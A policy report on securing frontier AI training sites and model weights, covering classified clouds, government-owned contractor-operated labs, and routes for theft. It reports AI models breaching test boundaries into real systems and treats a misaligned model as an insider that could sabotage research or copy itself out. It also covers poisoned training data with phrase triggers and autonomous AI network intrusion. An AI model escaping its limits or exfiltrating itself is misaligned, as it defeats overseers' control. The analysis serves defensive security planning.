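In May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official label that presumably refers to more sensitive networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling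 the details, so an agreement didn't mean that a company's models were ready to use.

Even unclassified deployments can be slow. On February 9, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with three million users (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By June, the launch was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). ChatGPT went live on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), almost seven months after the announcement. In that time, a frontier model can fall well behind the newest ones.

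The platform's users also got less than ordinary customers do. One official told Vincent that they couldn't build agents on it, and that they could do in twenty minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, but the lack of agents is a serious limitation because agents now do so much of the useful work.

### New capacity

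In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers. That is close to what the hardware at Colossus 2 draws today, but Amazon will divide the capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handles unclassified work. The company planned to break ground in 2026 but did not name the sites or give a detailed schedule, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

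The budget works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion for an ordinary data center. Secret-level security could still add to the cost, since the lower figure may reflect Amazon's ability to use its own chips, which probably cost it less than Nvidia's, or a different way of counting power from Epoch AI's.

Amazon and Nvidia have a more specific plan to deploy 100,000 chips for work at Impact Level 6 and above. They announced it in August 2026, along with two million chips for Amazon's worldwide infrastructure in 2027 and 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). The 100,000 chips for classified work would need very roughly 200 megawatts, about a sixth of what the hardware at Colossus 2 draws. That would be a lot of computing for running finished models, but too little for a leading training site,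 even if Amazon put all the chips in one place.

Other agencies and companies are also adding classified clouds. In June 2026 NNSA set one up with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes information on nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). A month later the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to offer AI computing inside SCIF-accredited data centers. CoreWeave intends to support both training models and running finished ones there, and Leidos will help with accreditation.

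Amazon still has to persuade many intelligence officials to move work to its cloud. In July 2026 it launched a $1 billion incentive program to help agencies do so (Edwards 2026, *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments*). This suggests that a lot of secret work was still running on the agencies' own systems thirteen years after the first contract.

### Would the same approach work for frontier training?

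The intelligence clouds are good evidence that private employees can run large computer systems under top-secret rules for years. A government that wanted to secure a training site would not have to staff it with civil servants, and it could copy much of the clouds' approach to clearances, buildings and inspections.

The incentives at a secured training site would be quite different, though. An intelligence agency owns the data in its cloud, so it can decide how much protection the data deserves and pay for it. At a training site, the AI developer would own the weights and bear most of the delay, while the government might want far more protection than the developer would choose. The cloud contracts don't show how to split the cost. Officials might also inspect less carefully when a failure would expose a company's secrets instead of their own.

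Amazon's "AI Factories", a recent product, come a little closer to the training case. NVIDIA describes them as dedicated machines that Amazon operates inside a customer's data center. Customers have been able to run Anthropic's Claude models on them since December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Anthropic is evidently willing to let its models run in buildings that neither it nor Amazon owns, provided the arrangements satisfy it. But these are finished models, and a customer doesn't need to see the methods used to train them.

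The biggest difference is probably how the software changes. Amazon can do most of its engineering outside the air gap and bring in finished versions. An AI developer would have to move much of its research inside, because its unfinished code and experiments are among the things it most needs to protect. OpenAI waited months for officials to test ChatGPT, but researchers who change their code every day couldn't wait that long for each version.

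Officials could instead approve the developer's process for making changes, such as a rule that a second engineer must review new code before it runs. This would be much faster, but security would then depend heavily on the developer's own staff. CoreWeave's planned classified training service may give some early evidence of whether researchers can work at a reasonable speed under such rules. Its first users will probably be small teams adapting existing models to secret data, which is much easier than having hundreds of researchers build a new one.

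Relying on a single supplier would also be riskier for training than for using finished models. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic in about seven months because other companies had finished models that did similar work. A developer that had a dispute with its landlord and had to leave would need another secured campus of similar size, and none exists today.

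## Could a government-owned, contractor-operated facility train frontier models?

If the government owned the campus and the machines, it could replace the company running them without building a second campus. It can already replace the contractors at its nuclear weapons plants and at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). Universities and companies have run sites like these since 1943, but none of the sites has trained a frontier model.

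### How the contracts work

The Army used this arrangement for the Manhattan Project because it needed expertise it didn't have. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran a plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. DuPont asked only for its costs plus one dollar and gave up any patents. The government agreed to cover the company's losses if the untried process went wrong.

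Modern contracts have kept much of this. The Energy Department owns the land, buildings and equipment, and signs a management and operating contract with an outside organisation, often a partnership that universities and companies set up for the purpose. The operator employs the staff. If it loses the contract, most of them stay and work for the next operator.

GAO's *National Laboratories* (1999) explains that the department reimburses all of an operator's "allowable" costs, meaning those that federal rules accept. The operator earns its profit from a separate fee, part of which usually depends on how officials rate its performance. Fees at the science laboratories tend to be about 1% of the budget or less. For a one-gigawatt data center that cost $8.5 billion a year, a 1% fee would be $85 million a year, probably far less than a leading AI developer would hope to make from the same machines.

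Federal employees in a site office approve major decisions and help rate the operator. The operator's staff greatly outnumber them, and they haven't always worked nearby. GAO's *Energy Management* (1991) examined an office in Albuquerque that administered the contracts for four large weapons plants, some over a thousand miles away.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government also covers operators' liability for nuclear accidents, up to many billions of dollars. A university or other non-profit operator can generally keep the patents on its inventions, and the government gets a free licence to use them. If the operator is a large company, the government normally owns the patents unless it waives its claim. The government can keep the rights to weapons-related inventions whoever the operator is.

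A frontier data center would add substantially to what the government spends on these contracts. GAO found that the government spent almost $193 billion on them from fiscal year 2006 to 2016, or about $17.5 billion a year. A one-gigawatt data center would cost about half that much each year.

### Break-ins and leaks

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee plant where the government stores bomb-grade uranium. They spent about two hours on the site and painted slogans on the wall of the uranium storehouse before a guard stopped them. Guards inside the building had heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance. A camera that should have shown the activists had been broken for months.

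The Energy Department's inspector general found that responsibility for security at Y-12 was badly divided. One company ran the plant and maintained the cameras, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials on the site knew about the backlog of repairs but thought they were supposed to leave it to the contractors. NNSA later cut the plant operator's fee by about $12 million and put the guards under its control. An AI campus could easily have the same problem, since one company may build it, another may train models there and a third may supply the guards.

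The activists never got into the storehouse, but classified documents did leave Los Alamos in 2006. An archivist who worked for a subcontractor took them home, some on paper and some on a thumb drive, and the laboratory found out only because local police came across them during a drug investigation. The archivist had a clearance and a legitimate reason to handle the documents, and a computer in the secure area had a working USB port. The same gap at a training site could let an employee leave with research code or a model's weights, since portable drives can now hold terabytes.

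Strict security can also lead to expensive false alarms. In 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work after two disks of classified data seemed to be missing. Some parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months, and estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only made labels for them. An AI developer that lost several months this way could fall well behind its competitors.

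A private data center could make any of these mistakes, and its owner might not tell anyone. Still, Y-12 had armed guards, several fences and a much longer history of dealing with spies than any AI company has, so government ownership doesn't guarantee good security.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and scientific data into a single platform, and to aim to have a first version working within 270 days, by late August 2026.

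The platform is for science, and the order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which specialise in a field such as materials or fusion, and for AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A laboratory could do much of this by adapting models that companies have already trained.

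The Genesis order did not include its own funding. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, gives a headline figure of $5 billion, which would buy only about 110 megawatts of AI computing even if the Department of Energy spent nothing on research. But the department is supporting 297 research projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other science to the mission.

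### Supercomputers built with AI companies

The Energy Department is also getting new supercomputers through partnerships that companies partly fund. The largest is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Argonne announced in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that a smaller machine, Equinox, would have 10,000. Nvidia and Oracle are the partners in both.

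Scientists are meant to use the two machines to train "new frontier models" for open science, according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*. Solstice would have been big enough to train them in early 2025. One Blackwell chip does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit, so Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. The world's largest AI data center had 200,000 in February 2025 and the equivalent of 300,000 that June.

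Private sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than five times as many as Solstice, and that the largest training run in late 2027 might use 2.5 million. The gap in electricity is similar. At about two kilowatts per chip, Solstice would need very roughly 200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's computing hardware at 946 megawatts in early November 2026, and its latest estimate is 1,246 megawatts.

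The Argonne machines also seem to be late. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported that the smaller one would arrive in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* page still described both as in the "early stages of development".

Oak Ridge has made more progress with Lux, which has just over 4,000 AMD chips. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, and it ranked 14th in the world on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). In a year, Lux could do about as much AI calculation as Colossus 2 could do in three days at its projected capacity. The second machine, Discovery, is due in 2028 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest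 AI supercomputers*).

Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates Lux for the department, and AMD shares the cost. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and the other half to paying users, including AMD, which will use the machine for development and testing. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood understands that AMD will buy its time from the laboratory roughly at cost. If so, AMD is partly an investor and partly a customer, whereas under the traditional contract the operator spends the government's money.

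Lux uses the department's "Moderate" security controls, the same level as the laboratory's main supercomputer for open science. These allow export-controlled data, but they would protect a company's model less well than the weapons laboratories protect their secrets.

Los Alamos offers more protection, but on an even smaller machine. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, and to let researchers from three weapons laboratories use it. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI had trained the model elsewhere, so the laboratory only had to run it, which takes much less computing than training.

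The table gives the main machines. The power figures for the laboratory machines are rough estimates from the number and type of chips.

| Machine | Place | AI chips | Who pays and operates | Power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia | Government machine, run by the laboratory | About 3 MW | Running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network since August 2025 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD | AMD and the department pay; the laboratory operates | About 8 MW | Entered the world ranking in November 2026 |
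| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | About 20 MW | In early development in July 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | Same partnership, with industry investment | About 200 MW | In early development in July 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis | Far more than any of these | SpaceXAI owns and operates | 1,246 MW | Running and expanding |

Los Alamos will get two more machines, called Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026) says they will use Nvidia's next generation of chips, but gives no chip count.

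### Who would own the model?

A true GOCO training site would go further than any of these partnerships. The government would own the chips, and an AI developer would operate them under contract to train a model for it. The weights would probably belong in large part to the government. Laboratory contracts normally give the government unlimited rights to data and software first produced under the contract, although nobody has tested how this applies to a frontier model. The Genesis order required the Energy Department to set "clear policies" on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, so officials evidently thought the existing rules were inadequate.

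Government ownership of the weights would make the model easier to protect, because the government could classify them. The site could then have the accredited rooms, clearances and encryption devices that a company can't normally get for its own model.

The developer would have good reasons to refuse, though. It would have to bring its best training methods to the site, and the government could later hire a competitor to run it. Most of the staff would then work for that competitor. Keeping the staff when the contractor changes is a big advantage at Los Alamos, but an AI company would see it as handing over its trade secrets. Some employees might leave rather than switch employers, since their shares in the old company could be worth more than their salaries.

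Salaries would also be a problem. Federal law currently caps the pay a contractor can charge to the government at somewhat over $600,000 a year per person, while top AI researchers can earn millions. An agency head can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a company can top up salaries with its own money, but a fee of 1% would cover little of the difference. The clearances needed for classified work would also exclude most researchers who aren't US citizens.

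Researchers' freedom to publish would depend on what kind of laboratory the site resembled. Scientists at Argonne and Oak Ridge publish most of their work, while those at the weapons laboratories need a classification review first. A frontier site would presumably follow the stricter practice, at least for training methods. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so their researchers might mind this less than academics would.

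It's harder to see how the site would earn revenue. Energy Department rules bar a laboratory from competing directly with private companies when it does work for outside customers, and a government site that sold access to a chatbot would be competing directly with them. Congress could change the rule, or the government could license the model to companies and let them sell it. Otherwise taxpayers would cover the whole cost, while a private developer can use its customers' payments to buy the next generation of chips.

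The developer would also want protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents, so it would not help if someone used a stolen model to attack a power grid. The government could try to use Public Law 85-804, which lets agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work connected with national defence. The developer would then have less to lose from carelessness, so officials would need to inspect its work more closely.

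Many of these difficulties disappear if the AI developer is a customer of the laboratory instead of its operator. Companies that pay the full cost of using the department's research facilities can generally keep their data and inventions. Half of Lux already works this way, and a bigger machine could too. But then the government would not own the weights, and it would lose much of its reason for building the site.

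### National projects

People who want the government to lead AI development often mention the Manhattan Project, but they don't all want the government to own the facilities. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and funding, which sounds more like defense procurement than a government-owned laboratory such as Los Alamos.

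Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a closer partnership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the leading companies to join a government-led project more or less voluntarily and a few hundred of their researchers to move to a secure site. He compared this to the Defense Department's relationship with companies such as Lockheed Martin, so the companies could still own much of the equipment.

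The main attraction of a single project is that it could pool chips and researchers now spread over several companies. The government would also have fewer sites and people to protect, and the developers would no longer be racing each other. But one theft could expose everything, someone might abuse the project, and it would have no American rival whose results could show when its approach was wrong.

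The government faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons, and in 1952 it set up a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give Los Alamos competition. The two still review each other's designs. A national AI project could likewise have two or more operators, each with its own site, but it would lose some of the benefit of pooling chips.

### Would it be too slow?

Cost-plus contracts can move quickly, although a common objection to any such project is that they are too slow for AI. Under a cost-plus contract at Hanford, DuPont's workers built the world's first full-size nuclear reactor in about a year. Reimbursing a contractor's costs does weaken its incentive to save money. Barber (2019) reports in *GAO Finds Energy Department Contractor Reviews Need More Cost Data* that GAO found the Energy Department's reviews of its contractors should pay more attention to cost control.

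DuPont had wartime priority for materials and workers, and very few people could delay its work. Recent projects have gone much more slowly. NNSA promised to finish a new uranium building at Y-12 by the end of 2025 for $6.5 billion, but the estimate has since passed $10 billion and the completion date has slipped into the 2030s.

A data center is simpler than a uranium plant, so the laboratories' supercomputers are a better comparison. The laboratories usually buy them at a fixed price, and it still takes years. Oak Ridge announced its Frontier supercomputer in May 2019 and had it working at full speed three years later. Argonne's Aurora, originally due in 2018, opened to researchers in January 2025 after Intel cancelled the chip it was supposed to use. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate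 the record would grow about 35-fold in three years, so a machine planned as the world's largest would be a minor one by the time it opened.

Officials also tend to change their requirements. GAO found that such changes contributed to most of the Energy Department's cancelled solicitations and terminated contracts. In 2022 NNSA cancelled a competition to run Y-12 and a weapons plant in Texas after choosing a winner. The requirements for an AI site would change far more often than those for a weapons plant, because a new generation of chips may need different power and cooling.

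The new partnerships may be faster. Lux entered the world ranking about a year after its announcement, probably because AMD was paying part of the cost and already had the chips. But Lux is small, and Equinox has been slower even though it also has private partners. The department would also struggle to scale up this approach with its own money, because at $44 billion per gigawatt, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost more than the department's annual budget.

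To get a frontier GOCO site within a year or two, the government would probably have to buy or lease a campus that a company had already built. That would avoid most of the delay, but the building would not have been designed for SL5, and retrofitting it with shielding, separate cabling and isolated enclaves could take much of the time saved.

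## Which threats does a secured government site stop, and which remain?

A fully secured government site could give an AI developer a fence with armed guards, accredited rooms, staff with security clearances, help from counterintelligence agencies, and an air gap. A company that only leases federal land might get none of these. Even the full set protects only the copies of a model inside the site. After training a successful model and storing its weights, the developer soon lets researchers and testers work with the weights, copies them to the data centers that serve customers, and often gives partners access too.

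### Training

During training, a model's weights are in the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves checkpoints to disk. To steal a checkpoint, a burglar would have to get in, find the right drives and, in a well-run data center, also get the decryption keys. No publicly known theft of a frontier model began with a break-in, so fences and guards mainly stop a method thieves haven't yet needed, though they may matter more as developers close off easier routes. They also make it harder to sabotage the power supply or cooling, but they can't stop a missile.

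A large site helps protect against signal leakage, as shielding does, because it keeps spies farther away. In open air, radio waves weaken with the square of the distance, so a spy 1,000 metres away receives about a hundredth of the power available at 100 metres. Leaked signals would normally carry far too little data to reconstruct terabytes of weights, but they could reveal an encryption key, which is only a few hundred bits long and would let a spy decrypt a stolen copy. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified facilities, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against signal leakage, so accreditation would add protection that most commercial sites lack.

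A site's perimeter security doesn't stop hardware that was tampered with before delivery. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought such tampering would be much harder for amateurs than for well-resourced attackers, because it takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-running operation. An intelligence agency might be able to warn the developer about a compromised supplier that a private company is unlikely to discover by itself. An air gap also makes it harder for a tampered chip to send out stolen weights, but the chip could still spoil a training run without sending anything.

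Malicious software is a more common problem. The same experts thought that attackers at every level of skill could exploit the open-source software that most AI development depends on. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed the update. Air-gapped sites need updates too, and the staff who carry them in can bring in malicious code. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on portable drives.

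The developer also has to bring in enormous amounts of training data, and guards, clearances and shielding don't protect against material an attacker may have planted in it. Such material could, for example, make the finished model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. Thiergart and colleagues would make the developer keep all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks clear it, but they acknowledge that the best available checks don't work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

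### Storage

A finished model's size gives it some protection. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason, and the slow outgoing link in the draft SL5 standard relies on it.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out over an outgoing link of 1 gigabit per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

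A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time. Rounding each number to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and many models still work fairly well afterward.

| Speed of the outgoing link | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed weights (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 50 kilobits per second | About 10 years | About 2.5 years |

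Whether 185 days is long enough depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. IAPS's *After Mythos* estimates that China's AI developers are seven to eight months behind the leading American ones. A Chinese developer that stole the full weights over a 1-megabit link would get them only a month or two before it could expect to build a similar model. It would get the compressed version about six months before then. A 1-megabit limit is probably too generous for a new frontier model, and a limit closer to 50 kilobits would be much safer. A criminal group that could never build such a model might still be willing to wait for the transfer to finish.

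The limit also gives the site's security team more time to notice the theft. But it applies only to the network, so the site would also need to block unauthorised portable drives and search people as they leave.

### AI models that break into networks

A limit built into hardware has become more valuable because AI models can now break into well-defended networks by themselves. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test in which two OpenAI models did this on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute didn't plant a weak route for the models to find.

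The models had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

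Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. The models had no login credentials, but a setup error let them reach internal services that they should have had to work towards, which effectively gave them a foothold inside the network from the start.

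The models also had no internet access or human guidance, which could have held them back. The institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

Testing GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards is also fairly realistic here, because a state that stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards and have roughly the version that the institute tested. It could then use that model to attack other developers.

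A typical successful run cost less than the $1,000 budget that RAND's security levels assume for the weakest class of attacker. Amateurs can't normally get a model like this that has no safeguards, but if Chinese developers remain seven to eight months behind and keep releasing their models' weights, amateurs could have a comparable one by mid-2027. Security measures that RAND expected in 2024 to stop criminals may then stop only those who are unusually careless.

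So far, real attackers using AI have mostly relied on old weaknesses. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but none of them exploited new weaknesses. The agency worries most that AI gives organisations less time to correct basic mistakes.

An air gap would remove the easiest starting point for an attack, a connection from the internet. It wouldn't help much against an attack already carried in with a software update. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An air gap easily achieves the first but makes the second harder, because updates take longer to reach the site. An AI attacker that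 got inside might therefore find older software than on an ordinary network.

The site would also need people who respond quickly to alarms. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a US government team's recent simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. One organisation's staff caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The attackers took over the main Windows network at both organisations, so a fast response to the first intrusion wasn't enough. In an AI data center, managers might hesitate to disconnect machines because every hour of lost computing is expensive.

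*After Mythos* proposes that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection and analysis to AI developers and to data centers that hold frontier weights. The agency might recognise foreign intelligence methods that a company's own team had never seen, but it could do this for a private data center too.

The safest approach is to assume that an AI attacker will eventually get past the software defences, and to rely more on physical limits. Even a skilled attacker that gets around a password system can't send data faster than a 50-kilobit-per-second link allows.

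### Researchers' access

The developer's own researchers need to use the weights, so some of them will be able to get past most of the site's defences. The best-documented espionage case at an AI company involved an employee, Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom a federal jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data center software to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear to be at work.

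An air-gapped site would have blocked Ding's uploads, and identity checks at the entrance would have caught someone else using his badge. Government investigators might also have found his Chinese business interests. But a data-transfer limit designed for terabytes of model weights would have been far less useful, because Ding took documents rather than a model.

People with government clearances steal secrets too. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a large number of National Security Agency files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, posted secrets online for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023, even though he worked in an accredited facility on a military base. Air Force investigators later found that some of his superiors had noticed suspicious behaviour and failed to report it properly.

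Teixeira typed out some of the secrets and photographed printouts of others. Nobody could steal a model this way, since 2 terabytes of text would fill roughly 670 million pages. An insider who wanted the weights would need a drive or a fast connection, and the draft SL5 standard makes both difficult. Besides its two-person rule, the draft requires the developer to test and sign any code before it runs in the weight enclave, so researchers can't write code there interactively, the way most do now.

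Two dishonest employees working together could still defeat some of these rules. Clearances reduce that risk. A counterintelligence agency can reduce it further because, unlike a company, it has spies who may learn that a foreign service has recruited an employee.

### Evaluation

Outside testers can normally do their work without a copy of the weights, by sending questions to the model and reading its answers, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra this way in November 2026. A spy who stole a tester's login could use the unrestricted model until the developer cancelled the login.

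At an air-gapped site, testers would have to work inside or at another site on the same isolated network. This would suit government testers, who often have clearances. It would be harder for academics and small companies, so a secured site could get fewer outside tests.

A model may also cause a security breach itself while it is being evaluated. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details. An air gap would have kept these models from reaching outside systems, whether the test was badly designed or the model ignored its limits.

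Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as an insider threat because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. A slow link would hold back an escaping model just as it holds back a human thief. It wouldn't stop the model from sabotaging work inside the site, and the current draft has no measures specifically for that.

### Copies that serve customers

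The slow link stops being practical when the developer starts selling access to the model. A chatbot might write about 200 characters a second for each user, so a 1-megabit-per-second link could serve only about 600 people at once. Serving a million at once takes about 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic could copy all 2 terabytes in less than twelve days.

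Developers normally copy a popular model to many data centers. Suppose the original is on a secured site with a 1-megabit limit, and 20 commercial data centers hold copies behind ordinary fast connections. A thief can break into the weakest of the 20 instead and copy the full weights in 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include attacks on such extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the 44 kinds of attack in their report.

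More sites also mean more chances of failure. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 18% per year. Making the original site perfectly safe wouldn't lower that figure.

Slowing down every connection wouldn't completely solve the problem either. If all 20 commercial sites somehow operated with 1-megabit links, a thief who got into all of them could copy a different twentieth of the model from each and finish in about nine days instead of 185. Breaking into 20 sites used to require a large team, but AI agents could make it much cheaper.

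Chips that met the SL5 draft's requirements would help, because the weights would stay encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Until chipmakers sell them, a developer could keep its most capable model inside the secured site and serve customers with a weaker one. Thiergart and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind. Their main example is a developer that has almost automated its own research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A secured site makes most sense for such a model, or for an ordinary model in the weeks or months before its release.

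### Partners

The two leaks of model weights that RAND pointed to in 2024 both came through partners. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the weights outside the company, so better security at its data centers would not have prevented the leak. The reported Mythos Preview breach also went through an outside party, although the users apparently gained access to the model but not its weights.

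Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier has to pay for more training. But security at the training site can't prevent distillation, because the original developer sells those answers to customers. The developer has to detect and block suspicious accounts instead.

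A government that uses the model also becomes a partner. Any copy it puts on its own classified network will probably be well protected but will add another place where an insider could steal the weights.

### What people know

Secured sites protect training methods least. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that a major discovery could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where others may see their screens.

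In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, The New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. A secured data center would have made no difference unless OpenAI had also moved its researchers' conversations onto the protected network.

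Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information into compartments, so that few employees know a complete method. This slows research, because people can't easily build on work they aren't allowed to see. AI tools can also undermine the compartments. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might show an employee material from a project they aren't allowed to see.

The highest levels of protection may require a company to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to, but researchers still eventually change jobs. Many leading AI researchers work in California, where the law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former employees aren't allowed to take files or reveal trade secrets, but they can't forget what they learned. Classifying the methods could bring criminal penalties for sharing them, but a company's own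 methods and weights normally don't qualify for classification.

### Which routes matter most?

The publicly known cases mainly involved insiders, partners, stolen or misused accounts, and internal discussions. None involved a break-in at a data center or signals leaking through its walls. But this sample is biased toward incidents that leave records, such as an engineer carelessly uploading files. A spy with a receiver outside the fence may leave none, and intelligence agencies rarely publicize the most skilled operations they discover.

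The evidence suggests that if a developer already serves a model from ordinary data centers, protecting the copies there and checking partners would probably do more good than moving the original to a fenced military site. For an unreleased model, the air gap, the slow link and careful control of insiders seem to matter most, with the fence and shielding supporting them.

No developer has yet tested a complete SL5 site. The team behind the draft standard is still building mock versions, according to MATS, an AI safety research program. The table is therefore a judgement of what a government site with all the protections described here could achieve.

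| Threat | Effect of the secured site | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Strong: fence, guards and alarms | Less protected buildings that hold copies |
| Signal leakage | Strong if the builder combines shielding with distance | Cooling openings; offices and homes outside the site |
| Remote intrusion | Strong with an air gap, weak with only a fence | Attacks carried in with updates; slow patching |
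| Insiders stealing weights | Fairly strong: vetting, two-person rules, slow link, searches | Trusted employees who work together |
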